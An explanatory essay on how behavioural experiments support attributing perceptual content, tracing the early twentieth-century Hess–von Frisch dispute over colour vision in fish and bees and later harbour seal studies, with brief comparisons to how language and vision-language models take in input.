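# Behavioural Evidence for Perceptual Content in Animals and Language Models

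## What it means to attribute perceptual content

Perceptual content is the way a perceptual state represents things as being, for example that a card is blue or that one line is longer than another. Unlike people, other animals cannot describe what they see, so biologists have to infer it from their behaviour. They have designed experiments to do this for more than a century, many of them about colour. Language models, which are neural networks that produce text, write fluent descriptions of colours and pictures, but it is unclear whether any state inside them represents those things in the way a perceptual state would.

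A honeybee that has found sugar water on a blue card returns, flies past several grey cards and lands on the blue one. A model given a photograph of the same card and a question about it writes "the card is blue". The bee's landing is neither true nor false, and it takes an argument to show that the bee has a state that represents the card. The model's sentence is true because English gives it a meaning regardless of what produced it. For the same reason, the sentence alone proves little about the model, since a printed label could carry the same words. In both cases an observer has an output and wants to know about the state that led to it.

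### Four claims about blue

"It sees blue" can mean at least four things:

1. The system responds differently to blue than to other stimuli.
2. The system sees the blue card.
3. The system sees the card as blue.
4. The system has a conscious experience of blue.

Discrimination, or responding differently to different stimuli, is common, and nobody concludes from it that a fruit-sorting machine sees a lemon as yellow. Skorupski and Chittka (2009) point out in *Is colour cognitive?* that these machines respond to the spectrum of light, and that some plants adjust their growth to the ratio of red to far-red light, not just to the amount of light.

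The difference between seeing the card and seeing it as blue is easier to overlook, and the philosopher Fred Dretske did most to draw it. His *What We See* separates seeing objects, seeing properties and seeing facts. If a daffodil looks exactly the same to two people but only one of them, a gardener, recognises it, both see the flower but only the gardener sees that it is a daffodil. Dretske's 1969 book *Seeing and Knowing*, in a passage reproduced in the PhilPapers forum post *Dretske on seeing*, defines seeing an object as visually differentiating it from its immediate surroundings. This requires the object to look some way to the viewer, but doesn't require the viewer to believe anything about it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Perception* calls this "simple seeing" and gives the example of a daydreaming pedestrian who steers around a bus stop without seeing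 that it is blue.

A person can also learn a fact about an object without seeing it. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2015) on another of Dretske's papers give the example of a shopper who learns from a label that something is an artichoke without seeing the artichoke. This example is relevant to any system that takes in words.

"Seeing as" can be mistaken in a way that "seeing that" cannot. Nobody can see that a card is blue unless it is blue, but a person can see a straight, half-submerged stick as bent, and a bee could in principle see a grey card as blue. This possibility of error makes "the bee sees the card as blue" a claim about content. It specifies how the bee's state represents the card, and so what the card would have to be like for the state to be right.

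The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Contents of Perception* gives the standard account, on which the content of an experience is the set of conditions under which the experience is accurate. If a red fish looks blue to you, your experience is inaccurate, but it would be accurate if the fish were blue. The entry adds that something can mislead you without itself being inaccurate, a caution that applies to both animals and machines. A car in the driveway may lead you to believe wrongly that your neighbour is home, but the car itself is not inaccurate. So a bee's landing on the wrong card does not by itself show that some state of the bee misrepresented the card.

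Suppose that special lighting makes a grey card reflect the same light to the bee as a blue card reflects in daylight, and the bee lands on it. If the bee's state represents the card as blue, the state is wrong. If the state only registers that a certain mixture of light is arriving, it is right, because that light did arrive. The landing is the same either way, and the difference lies entirely in the content that the observer assigns. (Theories of what fixes content try to say which assignment is correct.)

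Some philosophers deny that experiences can be accurate or inaccurate. On one view that the Stanford entry describes, experience only presents a person with a piece of the environment, and error arises when the person takes that piece to be a certain way. Since this view still allows for error in how the piece is taken, a version of the question about the bee remains. The entry deals only with conscious experiences, but beliefs and sentences also have accuracy conditions.

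The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy ties seeing something *as* blue, for example, to the possession of concepts, and suggests that wasps probably manage only simple seeing. Dretske (1981), in *Sensation and Perception*, uses information to explain what seeing-as adds to simple seeing, and he leaves open whether an animal needs language for it. His example is a speedometer with 100 equally likely readings, from 0 to 99 miles per hour, wired to a device that sounds one of four tones. The reading carries $\log_2 100$, or about 6.6, bits of information. The tone for speeds from 25 to 49 carries only $\log_2(100/25) = 2$ bits, because every speed in that range sets it off. The device sorts speeds into classes by discarding the differences within each class, and for Dretske all recognition works this way. A child with sharp eyes may take in more detail from a daffodil than her short-sighted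 teacher does, but she does not see that it is a daffodil until she can extract that fact from the detail.

A bee that treats a pale blue square and a dark blue triangle alike, and treats both differently from a yellow square, is responding to something close to colour rather than to shape or brightness. However, Dretske does not count the tone device as a genuine perceiver, partly because it cannot learn to sort tones differently. Learning is therefore stronger evidence of perception than a fixed response.

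In *Animal colour vision*, a review of the behavioural tests, Kelber, Vorobyev and Osorio (2003) find no evidence that animals sort colours into categories such as yellow and red. Saying that a bee "sees the card as blue" can therefore only mean that the bee represents the card as having the colour that its own visual system assigns to such cards. The bee's colour boundaries may differ from an English speaker's.

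Conscious experience is a separate question. Dretske reserves "see" for conscious seeing, but he accepts that researchers use "perceive" more widely, for getting information through any recognised sense. People with blindsight report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, yet they guess correctly about objects there more often than chance allows, so they perceive those objects under the wider usage. Choice experiments with bees provide evidence about this wider kind of perception, but they leave open whether bees have what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Consciousness* calls phenomenal consciousness, meaning that there is something it is like to be a bee.

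### From a response to a state

Nobody observes perceptual content directly, so the argument for it is an inference to the best explanation. The LibreTexts textbook chapter *Inference to the Best Explanation* gives a method for assessing such inferences: set out the argument, list serious rival explanations, and rank them. We can apply this method to the bee as follows.

Attributing perceptual content begins with a response pattern, such as a bee landing on a blue card far more often than on other cards. The experimenter then lists the states that could produce the pattern. The bee may be using the card's colour. It may instead remember where the card lay, smell traces of sugar water on it, approach short-wavelength light by a fixed reflex, or choose the card because it looks lighter or darker than its neighbours. The experimenter next adds controls to test particular alternatives. Moving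 the card prevents the bee from relying on its location. Using a clean card with no food on it removes the smell, and including grey cards in many shades, as the zoologist Karl von Frisch did in his bee experiments, prevents the bee from relying on brightness. If the bee still lands on blue, the experimenter attributes to it the state that best explains all the results.

Dretske reasons in the same way about people. Suppose someone is shown a row of thirteen grey balls for a second or two. If any of the balls had been black, the viewer would have spotted it at once. Dretske concludes that the viewer must have seen all thirteen, even without counting them or noticing any one in particular. He adds the condition that the information must not have come by way of some other object. For example, a person who learns from an icon on the screen that a phone battery is low has not seen the battery.

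Researchers disagree about how to rank the rival explanations that survive. In 1894 the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed that nobody should explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would do, a rule known as Morgan's canon. *Cognitive Simplicity as an Idealisation* argues that simplicity helps researchers think up hypotheses about behaviour but should not decide between them. In *Inference and Error in Comparative Psychology*, Halina (2015) discusses experiments on whether animals attribute mental states to others, and holds that sceptics who propose a confound need empirical support for it. This seems right for colour too. Brightness is a serious rival because many animals demonstrably respond to it, but an explanation invented to fit a single result, and which predicts nothing else, deserves much less weight.

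Even so, behaviour alone never rules out every rival explanation. A control eliminates only explanations that somebody thought of. Any set of tests is also finite, and more than one internal arrangement can produce the same responses across all of them. Sceptics cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on animal consciousness also argue that similar behaviour does not guarantee similar mechanisms, even in closely related species. Good controls can, however, reduce the rivals to a few strained ones. Knowledge of the animal's eyes and nerves can then rule out more of them, and for colour, much of that knowledge reduces to simple arithmetic.

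### Why one type of receptor is not enough

The colours humans see vary in three respects. Brightness is a colour's place on the scale from dark to light. Saturation is how far it departs from a neutral grey or white. Hue is the remaining difference, which we describe with words such as "red", "green" and "purple". Kelber and colleagues stress that nobody has shown that animals perceive these as separate qualities, and prefer to speak of achromatic cues, which depend on the intensity of light, and chromatic cues, which depend on its spectrum. Their working definition of colour vision is therefore the ability to discriminate two lights of different spectral composition whatever their relative intensity.

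A single type of receptor cannot support that ability. A light receptor absorbs some wavelengths more readily than others, but once it has absorbed a photon, its electrical response is the same whatever the photon's wavelength. This is the principle of univariance. If $I(\lambda)$ is the amount of light at each wavelength and $R_i(\lambda)$ is the sensitivity of receptor type $i$, then the receptor's catch is

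$$Q_i = \int I(\lambda)\,R_i(\lambda)\,d\lambda,$$

which is one number. Wavelength and intensity both go into it, and nothing in the result separates them again.

Suppose receptor A responds 0.8 per unit of green light and 0.4 per unit of blue. Ten units of green produce a response of 8, and so do twenty units of blue. No amount of training would let an animal with only receptor A tell these two lights apart. Suppose the animal also has receptor B, which responds 0.2 per unit of green and 0.6 per unit of blue. The same two lights produce responses of 2 and 12 in B.

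| Light | A | B | A + B | A − B | A ÷ B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units of green | 8 | 2 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 20 units of green | 16 | 4 | 20 | 12 | 4 |
| 10 units of blue | 4 | 6 | 10 | −2 | 0.67 |
| 20 units of blue | 8 | 12 | 20 | −4 | 0.67 |

Whether an animal with two receptors can distinguish colours depends on what its nervous system does with the signals. If it adds them, twenty units of green light and twenty of blue both give a total of 20, and the animal is colour-blind again. If it compares them, it can tell the lights apart. The difference between the signals is positive for green and negative for blue at either intensity, and their ratio stays the same when the light gets stronger.

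This kind of comparison is called opponent processing. Skorupski and Chittka define it broadly, as any mechanism that extracts a colour signal by comparing inputs from different receptors or combinations of receptors. Kelber and colleagues review psychophysical evidence that the human visual system converts the signals from three types of cone into one achromatic signal and two opponent ones. Honeybees also have three types of receptor, with peak sensitivities at 344 nanometres (ultraviolet), 436 nanometres (blue) and 556 nanometres (green). So bees have the receptors that colour vision needs, but we need behavioural evidence to show whether they compare the signals.

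An animal may respond differently to different colours without having a visual state that represents colour. Skorupski and Chittka discuss the example of male glow-worms, which fly to the green light of females and prefer a brighter green light to a dimmer one. When experimenters add some blue to the brighter light, the males choose the dimmer one. A single receptor driving the approach could not explain why adding light makes the lure less attractive, so signals from different receptors must interact somewhere. They may interact in the visual system, which would then contain a signal that varies with colour. Or they may interact later, in the circuits that control movement, where blue light would simply suppress the approach that green light triggers. The male would then need no visual state that represents the light's colour. Both arrangements predict the same choices, and Skorupski and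 Chittka conclude that behaviour alone cannot decide between them.

### What a language model takes in

It is less obvious what the stimulus is for a model. A text-only language model receives a string of characters, which software splits into short pieces called tokens and converts into lists of numbers. Layers of arithmetic, whose settings come from training on a large body of text, transform these lists into a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the string and repeats the process. The only stimulus is text, such as the word "blue" or the code #0000FF, which tells a screen to display blue. The input varies with the light in the room only if someone first puts that light into words or digits. A vision-language model also takes an image, in the form of a grid of pixels, each usually with three numbers for red, green and blue. In a common design,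 one network converts patches of the grid into lists of numbers, which the language model processes along with those for the text. The camera takes the place of the receptors, leaving the model to make the comparison. An experimenter can recolour the card in the picture without changing the question, much as a biologist swaps one card for another. But the question is also a stimulus. If it reads "What shade of blue is this card?", a model can answer "blue" without using the pixels.

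## Fish and bees: the first tests of colour vision

A bee can land on the right card without using the card's colour, much as a model can name the right colour without using the pixels. Biologists argued about this possibility from about 1909 to 1923. According to *Seeing in colour* (Dyer, Garcia and colleagues, 2015), many people then assumed that only a human brain could perceive colour. Carl von Hess, an eye specialist and physiologist, concluded more specifically from measurements that fish and invertebrates are totally colour-blind. Karl von Frisch, a younger zoologist in Munich, disagreed. In *Zur Streitfrage nach dem Farbensinn der Bienen* ("On the Dispute over the Colour Sense of Bees", 1919), he wrote that his findings conflicted with Hess's interpretation of the measurements, but not with the measurements themselves. So the dispute was largely about what an observer may infer from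 an animal's behaviour.

### Hess's brightness equations

Hess had been an assistant to the physiologist Ewald Hering, who studied colour blindness in people. A totally colour-blind person sees every colour as a shade of grey but can still tell many colours apart by how light or dark they look. Hess argued in 1912 that if someone calls a red object red, we still do not know whether it looks to that person as it looks to us. He thought an investigator could establish only which lights look the same to an eye and which look different.

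Many young fish swim towards light, and Hess used this to find out which lights looked equally bright to them. In one experiment he projected a spectrum onto the side wall of a tank and noted where the fish gathered. In another he lit half of the wall with a coloured light and the other half with white light or a second colour, then adjusted one lamp until the fish spread evenly through the tank. The result was a "brightness equation" relating the amounts of the two lights that attracted the fish equally.

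Hess used these measurements to work out how bright each part of the spectrum was for the fish, and compared the curve with those for people. People with normal colour vision see the spectrum as brightest in the yellow, while totally colour-blind people see it as brightest in the yellow-green to green and ending sooner on the red side. The fish's curve matched that of totally colour-blind people, as did the curves of the invertebrates Hess tested later, including bees.

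In his first report, in 1909, Hess wrote only that his results were consistent with fish being colour-blind. He allowed that fish might see colours, but with relative brightnesses different from those we see. Von Frisch complained that Hess later dropped this caution and claimed to have proved objectively that bees are totally colour-blind, although the evidence was of the same kind as before.

Hess knew that totally colour-blind people have a certain brightness curve, and he found the same curve in fish and bees. To prove from this that fish and bees are colour-blind, he also had to assume that no animal with colour vision could have that curve, and he never established this. Von Frisch replied that Hess had found one sign of human colour blindness and treated it as the whole condition. Total colour blindness, he argued, means distinguishing colours only by their brightness and not by their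 quality.

The imaginary receptors A and B show how a fish can produce a perfect brightness equation and still have good colour vision. Suppose a fish with both receptors swims towards whichever side of the tank produces the larger total, A + B. Equal amounts of green and blue light produce the same total, so the fish spread evenly and Hess records a brightness equation. But if the fish uses the difference, A − B, when looking for food, it can still tell the two lights apart.

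Von Frisch and Kupelwieser had made the same point about small crustaceans in 1913, in *Über den Einfluss der Lichtfarbe* ("On the Influence of the Colour of Light"). They wrote that even if brightness alone determined where the animals gathered in a spectrum, the animals might still have a colour sense that did not affect their movement towards light.

Later work suggests that honeybee vision works roughly this way. All three receptor types contribute to colour, but the bees' sense of brightness depends mainly on the receptor that responds best to green, so a brightness curve that peaks in the green is roughly what we should expect. It is less clear whether the other two receptors also contribute to movement towards light. Hess may well have measured the bees correctly and still been wrong about their colour vision.

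### Minnows on yellow paper

Von Frisch first tried to show colour vision in fish through changes in their skin. The minnow, a small freshwater fish, quickly becomes lighter or darker to match the ground beneath it, and more slowly takes on the ground's colour. Von Frisch put one minnow over grey paper and another over yellow. If the two fish looked equally light, he took the papers to be equally bright for them. If the fish over yellow then turned yellower and the other did not, he concluded that it was responding to colour.

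Hess objected that von Frisch was using the minnow as a measuring instrument without checking how sensitive it was. He had found that minnows took on a similar shade over two grounds that differed in brightness. Two minnows could therefore look alike while the papers beneath them differed in brightness, and this difference might explain why only one fish changed colour. The objection was fair, and the obvious way to answer it would be to try many shades of grey and see whether any turned a minnow yellow.

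Much of the argument was about whether minnows turned yellow over yellow ground at all. Hess repeated the experiment with groups of minnows, first in dim daylight over surfaces lit from below, and reported that yellow ground had no detectable effect on them. Von Frisch then repeated his own version with Richard von Hertwig, a prominent Munich zoologist. Von Frisch reports that they moved each of 22 minnows between grounds several times. Two fish that he describes as abnormal did not change, and the other 20 turned yellow every time they were over yellow.

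Both men may have accurately reported what they saw. In 1914 other researchers found that only minnows from some places adapt to the colour of the ground. Minnows also change colour when noise or a move to another tank disturbs them, so their colour changes are difficult to use as a test of colour vision.

Even if a yellow ground made the fish turn yellow and no shade of grey could, this would not show that they have a visual state that represents the ground as yellow. As with the glow-worms, the receptor signals might interact only in the circuits that control the response.

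Von Frisch also trained fish to look for food on coloured glass tubes, then tested them with the same kind of tubes without food. This requires more of the fish, because they have to learn what the colour signals. The results were hard to interpret. In tests with coloured dummies, fish trained on yellow also went to red, and fish trained on red also went to yellow. The fish may have seen yellow and red as the same colour or the same shade of grey, or they may have seen a difference and ignored it.

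### A blue card among greys

Von Frisch (1914), in *Der Farbensinn und Formensinn der Biene* ("The Colour Sense and Form Sense of the Bee"), tested honeybees with a method that did not require him to match brightness in advance. The ant researcher Auguste Forel had proposed the idea a few years earlier. Von Frisch reasoned that a yellow paper looks the same as a grey of a certain brightness to a totally colour-blind animal. A series of greys from white to black in fine enough steps must contain that grey, so the animal will confuse the two and cannot reliably find the yellow paper.

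This gives an operational definition of colour vision, one based on the outcome of a procedure. An animal has colour vision if it can reliably tell a coloured surface from greys of every brightness. The experimenter does not need to know how bright the coloured paper looks to the animal. The minnow experiments were weak because they depended on knowing this. Whether passing such a test is enough for seeing the colour of an object is a further question.

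The range of greys matters because an animal with a single type of receptor can tell papers apart only by how strongly they stimulate that receptor. If every grey on the table is lighter than the blue paper, the animal can find the blue by choosing the darkest paper. It can also pick out the blue by brightness if the greys are so widely spaced that none comes close to it. With too few greys, an experimenter can mistake the use of brightness for colour vision, as researchers later did with harbour seals.

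We can estimate how fine von Frisch's series was. He began with 30 greys and later used 15. Suppose, for illustration, that the black paper reflected 4 per cent of the light and the white paper 90 per cent, and that each grey was brighter than the one before it by the same factor. For a series of $n$ papers this factor is

$$r = \left(\frac{90}{4}\right)^{1/(n-1)},$$

which is about 1.11 for 30 papers and 1.25 for 15. A blue paper whose brightness falls within the series can be at most half a step from the nearest grey. This is a difference of about 5 per cent with 30 papers and 12 per cent with 15. To pass the test on brightness alone, a bee would have to recognise differences that small from memory.

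Von Frisch trained bees to feed from a small glass dish of sugar water on a blue paper, which he moved about among grey ones. In the test, he replaced all the papers with new ones, rearranged them and offered no sugar, and the bees still landed on the blue one (Menzel and Daumer, 2025, *Karl von Frisch*).

Von Frisch reports that bees trained on blue picked it out of the full grey series in all 15 tests, and bees trained on yellow did so in all 7. Training also worked with orange-red, a yellowish green, violet and purple. In case the bees were responding to a smell from the coloured papers, he covered the papers with a sheet of glass. In one demonstration he slid the glass sideways, so that the cluster of bees above the blue paper was above a grey one. Within about half a minute the cluster broke up and a new one formed over the blue.

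Von Frisch also tested Hess's theory directly. Hering had once asked a totally colour-blind person to match coloured papers with greys that looked identical. Von Frisch laid one of the blue papers beside its matching grey. If bees saw as Hess claimed, they could not have told the two apart, but they gathered on the blue and ignored the grey.

Bees failed the test with a red paper, which they confused with black, and they also confused a blue-green paper with a grey. Hess and von Frisch agreed about the red, and physiologists later explained it by finding that the bee's longest-wavelength receptor responds best to green. The failure with red also makes the bees' successes more convincing, because if they had been finding coloured papers by smell or texture, they would probably have found the red one too.

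Von Frisch tested many bees at once, which weakened his evidence because bees attract one another. When he offered bees trained on blue only greys and a yellow or green paper, large clusters formed on a dark grey, a medium grey, a light grey and once on the green. He thought a few bees had settled at random and attracted others. The hundreds of bees on the blue paper therefore did not all choose it independently. But chance clustering would have favoured different papers in different tests, and the bees went to the blue whenever it was among the greys.

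Hess argued that the bees' visits to blue might have nothing to do with training, because bees trained on grey had also gone to blue and purple papers. Von Frisch answered that this objection rested on two ambiguous tests and would not matter even if it were correct, since untrained bees that flew to blue and passed over greys of every brightness would still be telling blue from grey. He was right about discrimination, but the role of training matters more for the question of content, because a learned response is stronger evidence of content than a fixed one.

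The argument between Hess and von Frisch ended only when Hess died in 1923, although according to Menzel and Daumer a live demonstration to zoologists in Freiburg in 1914 had resolved it. The demonstration may have persuaded much of the audience, but Hess declared that it had removed the last support for colour vision in bees, and von Frisch was still answering him in 1919.

### Different in what way?

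Hess made his best objection near the end, in 1922. He wrote that von Frisch's experiments show, at most, that one surface looks different to the bees from the others. He argued that they do not show how it looks different, which is all that matters for the question of colour vision.

The objection also applies to Hess's own work. His brightness equations show that two lights attract a fish equally, but they don't show how either light looks to it. The objection also understates what von Frisch established with the grey cards. By including a grey close to every possible brightness, he ruled out the explanation that the blue paper only looked lighter or darker. The bees must therefore have distinguished the blue by the spectrum of its light, unless the controls missed some other cue. It remains unknown how this difference appears to the bee, if it appears at all.

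The bees' mistakes provide some further evidence about what they represented. When von Frisch set out a series of coloured papers, bees trained on blue also visited violet and purple but mostly avoided yellow. Bees trained on yellow treated orange-red and green as similar to it. So the bees not only distinguished blue from grey but also grouped the coloured papers consistently.

But von Frisch read too much into these groupings when he concluded that bees could not tell apart the shades within each group. He had already warned against this kind of inference. When he tried to train bees on a medium grey, they visited lighter and darker greys about equally, but he cautioned that this did not mean they could not see the difference. Bees that Hess had taken from the hive and shut in a container did run towards the slightly brighter of two surfaces. The same caution applies to blue and violet.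 In 1972 von Helversen trained bees individually and found that, around 400 and 500 nanometres, they could distinguish lights only 4.5 nanometres apart with 70 per cent accuracy. Von Frisch's bees may have seen that the violet paper differed from the blue one and visited it anyway.

Both men relied on assumptions that their experiments did not test when they said more about what the animals saw. Hess assumed that all eyes have the same basic properties, so a human eye could serve as the standard for a fish or a bee. He relied heavily on this assumption when he attacked von Frisch's comparison of bees with red-blind people. Hess used a spinning disc, on which sectors of different papers blend into one colour, and adjusted the sectors until the disc matched a given paper for a red-blind person. A purple paper matched a disc with 27 degrees of blue, and a blue-green paper matched one with 82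 degrees, with white and black filling the rest of each disc. The blue-green therefore looked bluer than the purple to this person. Yet von Frisch's bees had confused the purple with blue and the blue-green with grey, which Hess called absurd.

It would be absurd only if bees saw exactly as red-blind people do. Von Frisch had claimed that the two kinds of vision were alike in essentials, and he had mentioned differences. He added that a red-blind man he tested himself needed 106 degrees of blue, not 27, to match the purple. If red-blind people differ that much from one another, their vision is a poor standard for judging an insect's.

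Von Frisch assumed that the colours of living things serve a purpose. In 1911 he said that anyone who saw the splendid colours of some fish at spawning time would find it hard to believe that fish are colour-blind. He admitted that such "intuitive arguments" should not count for much, but he kept returning to them. In 1912 he noted that wind-pollinated flowers are mostly plain while insect-pollinated flowers are often brightly coloured, and he was uncomfortable attributing this to chance. *Die angebliche Farbenblindheit der Bienen und Fische* ("The Alleged Colour Blindness of Bees and Fish"), a short notice in an entomological journal, made a similar argument against Hess, pointing to the colours found throughout nature.

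Hess replied that water absorbs so much light that the fishes' colours disappear a few metres down. Von Frisch answered that they disappear to Hess's eyes, but not necessarily to a fish's. The argument from flowers is better than the one from fish because it compares two groups of plants. It suggests that insects respond to something about how flowers look. But a yellow petal also differs from a green leaf in brightness, so the argument cannot by itself rule out Hess's explanation. Von Frisch showed that bees can tell blue from grey without relying on this argument.

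### Ultraviolet and the later experiments

Von Frisch did not know that bees see ultraviolet light. Kühn discovered this in the 1920s. *How do bees (and humans) see grey levels?* criticises the grey-card test because the grey papers were made of wood pulp and reflected no ultraviolet, so the test left out one of the bee's receptor types.

There is good reason to doubt that the greys looked colourless to the bees. Paper that reflects all the light humans can see but no ultraviolet lacks part of the spectrum bees can see, so it may look coloured to them. In some later experiments, bees learned to find white paper without ultraviolet as easily as they learned colours, but could not learn to find white paper that reflected ultraviolet. Von Frisch thought his bees were telling a colour from grey, but they may have been telling one colour from another.

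Even so, a colour-blind bee would probably have failed the test. The blue paper would closely match one of the greys for such a bee, unless it looked brighter or darker than all of them. This could happen if the blue paper reflected ultraviolet and bees judged brightness by ultraviolet alone, because every grey would then look almost black. But this is unlikely, because bees judge brightness mainly with the receptor that responds best to green.

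*How do bees (and humans) see grey levels?* makes a second criticism, that the result is uncertain because bees need a brightness difference of about 25 per cent to tell two greys apart. This coarse discrimination makes the test stricter. A colour-blind bee would confuse the blue paper with any grey within 25 per cent of its brightness, and even the series of 15 probably contained such a grey. The criticism would be serious if bees could detect differences much smaller than the steps between the papers.

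*How do bees (and humans) see grey levels?* also holds that bees have two working colour signals, not three. Bees would still have colour vision in that case, since two signals are enough for a comparison. Most of the evidence favours three. In 1956, Daumer trained individual bees and tested which mixtures of wavelengths they confused with other lights. He needed three primary lights, one each from the short, middle and long ranges of the bee's spectrum, to account for the results. Eight years later, recordings from single cells in the bee's eye showed three types of receptor, with peak sensitivities in those same ranges.

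More recent experiments have tested whether bees can use brightness at all when they look for food. Researchers rewarded the bees' correct choices and punished their errors to give them a reason to attend to brightness. The bees still failed to find targets that differed from the background almost only in brightness, even when the researchers varied the brightness widely. The targets were large in the bees' field of view, as a flower is from close up. Bees can tell black from white at this range, so they are not blind to brightness. When a coloured target takes up less than about 15 degrees of their view, they detect it by its contrast in the green receptor alone.

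## Harbour seals: brightness mistaken for colour

Seals judge brightness much more finely than honeybees, which probably judge it too coarsely to pass the grey-card test without colour vision. *The Sensory World of Otariids* (Hanke, Reichmuth and Cook, 2021) reviews measurements in which a South African fur seal detected a 10 per cent difference in brightness. Harbour seals needed a difference of about 14 per cent, and people need 11 to 14 per cent.

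### One type of cone

Vertebrates have two kinds of light receptor: rods, which work in dim light, and cones, which need more light. Most land mammals have two types of cone and can compare their signals, but seals have only one. *Visual pigments of marine carnivores* (Levenson et al., 2006) found no evidence of a short-wavelength cone in any of the seals and sea lions examined. By univariance, one type of cone cannot support colour vision.

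Several behavioural studies had nevertheless credited marine mammals with colour vision. In *Color discrimination by a bering sea spotted seal, Phoca largha* (1978), Wartzok and McCormick trained a seal to tell blue lights from orange ones and inferred that it had more than one type of cone. In *Color vision in the California sea lion (Zalophus californianus)* (1992), Griebel and Schmid tested whether three sea lions could pick out a coloured stimulus shown with two greys. All three could find blue, two could find green and none could find red. Griebel and Schmid concluded that sea lions have colour vision based on two types of receptor.

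Seals might discriminate colours by comparing signals from their cones and rods, which would reconcile the behaviour with the anatomy. Crognale and colleagues argued in *Cone spectral sensitivity in the harbor seal* (1998) that harbour seals must lack colour vision in bright light, and that any ability to discriminate colours would depend on intermediate light levels, at which rods and cones both work.

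Scholtyssek, Kelber and Dehnhardt (2014), in *Why do seals have cones?*, suspected that most of the animals had used brightness rather than colour, and pointed out that earlier researchers had underestimated how well these animals judge brightness. The sea lions' mistakes also didn't fit those expected of an animal that compares rods with cones. Such an animal should easily tell red from grey, because red light stimulates the cones much more than the rods. It should have trouble with a green of about 525 nanometres, which stimulates the two receptors in the same proportion as grey does. But none of the three sea lions could find red, and two could find green.

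### Nick and the brighter disc

The first experiment used Nick, a 12-year-old male harbour seal in Rostock, Germany. He worked in a closed chamber about as bright as a clear evening just after sunset (0.5 candelas per square metre), and the experimenter stayed behind a screen to avoid giving him hints. A monitor showed a blue disc and a green disc on a black background. Nick earned a herring if he touched the target beneath the blue disc.

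Blue was brighter than green in half of the pairs and darker in the other half. Nobody knew whether Nick would judge brightness with his rods or his cones, so Scholtyssek and colleagues calculated it for both. They measured the light from each disc and worked out each receptor's catch, $Q$, in the way described earlier. The contrast between two discs is then

$$C = \frac{Q_{\text{brighter}} - Q_{\text{darker}}}{Q_{\text{brighter}}},$$

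which is zero if the discs stimulate the receptor equally.

Nick guessed for the first 20 sessions and then began to improve. In sessions 31 to 37 he chose blue in 70.8 per cent of 192 trials, far more often than expected by chance. An experimenter who looked only at this figure could have reported that harbour seals see colour.

When the researchers separated the trials by brightness, they found that Nick had chosen blue 90 per cent of the time when it was the brighter disc and 51 per cent when it was the darker one. A seal using colour should have done about equally well in both cases. Nick seems to have chosen the brighter disc when he could easily tell which it was, and guessed otherwise.

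| Stimulus pairs | Contrast for rods | Contrast for cones | Nick's choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set, blue brighter | 79–98% | 19–100% | Blue in 90% |
| First set, blue darker | 20–40% | 81–100% | Blue in 51% |
| Second set, blue brighter | 68–73% | 0–20% | Mostly blue |
| Second set, blue darker | 69–72% | 91–94% | Mostly green |

It may seem odd that a preference for the brighter disc could raise his score at all, since blue was brighter only half of the time. Suppose Nick picks the brighter disc with probability $p$ when blue is brighter and with probability $q$ when green is brighter. He then chooses blue in a proportion

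$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,p + (1 - q)\,]$$

of all trials. If $p$ and $q$ are equal, this is one half. But in the first set the difference was much easier for his rods to detect when blue was brighter. With $p = 0.90$ and $q = 0.49$ the formula gives about 70 per cent, which is the score he achieved. Making blue brighter in half of the pairs had not been enough to remove the brightness cue, because the contrasts in the two halves were unequal.

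The second set corrected this by making the contrast for rods about 70 per cent in every pair. If Nick had learned to choose blue, he should have gone on choosing it. Instead his score fell to chance immediately, because he now chose the brighter disc whether it was blue or green. His choices also show that he was judging brightness with his rods. A seal using its cones would have struggled with the brighter blues in the second set and easily detected the brighter greens in the first.

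Nick had difficulty when the contrast between the coloured discs was only 20 to 40 per cent for his rods. Harbour seals can detect a contrast of 14 per cent, so he should have been able to tell which disc was brighter. The researchers therefore gave him pairs of grey discs with the same rod contrasts as the coloured pairs, and rewarded him for choosing the brighter one. He performed much as he had with the colours, so his difficulty with low contrasts in this task had nothing to do with colour.

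### Luca compares blue with green

Nick's results show that he did not use colour, but he may have seen it and ignored it because brightness was more noticeable. Failures of this kind are common in animal experiments and hard to interpret. *Light Perception in Two Strictly Subterranean Rodents* reports that mole-rats chose at random between nest boxes lit with blue and green light, and calls the result inconclusive because the animals might have seen the difference and had no preference.

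For the second experiment, the Rostock team used a seal called Luca, who had already learned to signal whether two stimuli were the same or different. *A harbor seal can transfer the same/different concept to new stimulus dimensions* (Scholtyssek, Kelber and colleagues, 2013) describes his training. He was first trained with only two shapes, and learned the correct response to those particular shapes. The researchers then used many more shapes, and eventually never showed him the same pair twice. After this he succeeded in transfer tests with 120 new problems. He also succeeded when the stimuli differed in pattern or brightness, although his training had involved only shape.

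These transfer tests matter because an animal can pass the training without learning to compare anything. One fish in *Same/Different Abstract Concept Learning by Archerfish (Toxotes chatareus)* completed its training with six shapes and then failed with six new ones.

Before they could test Luca with colours, the researchers had to find a blue and a green that looked equally bright to him. They showed him a fixed grey disc beside a blue disc set to one of 14 intensities, and rewarded him for choosing the brighter one. They took the blue to match the grey at the intensity where he chose each disc half the time. They did the same with green, then checked the result by comparing blue and green directly.

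Luca's match required about 1.1 times as many photons from the blue disc as from the green one. The calculated ratio was 0.8 for rods and 2.8 for cones. His result is closer to the rod figure, especially since the lens and other parts of a seal's eye absorb some blue light before it reaches the rods. If the researchers had matched the discs for cones, the blue would have looked more than twice as bright to Luca as the green, and he could have signalled "different" without seeing any colour.

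In the test, one stimulus appeared on the left of the monitor and another appeared on the right five seconds later. Luca touched a target to signal "same" and stayed still to signal "different". Some pairs were grey shapes, and others were identical shapes filled with the matched blue and green.

| What the pair could differ in | "Different" responses when the two were the same | "Different" responses when they differed |
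|---|---|---|
| Shape | 24% | 84% |
| Colour | 24% | 26% |

Luca signalled "different" almost exactly as often for two blue shapes, or two green ones, as for one of each. With 50 trials of each kind, the gap of two percentage points is one trial. By a rough estimate of the statistical error, the true gap could be up to about 19 points, so he may have been slightly sensitive to colour, but far less than to shape.

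Luca's result is better evidence of absence than Nick's failure to learn. Luca already knew the task, so he did not have to discover which feature earned the fish. His success with shapes in the same sessions rules out poor motivation. When he saw a blue shape and a green one, he usually touched the target for "same" rather than guessing.

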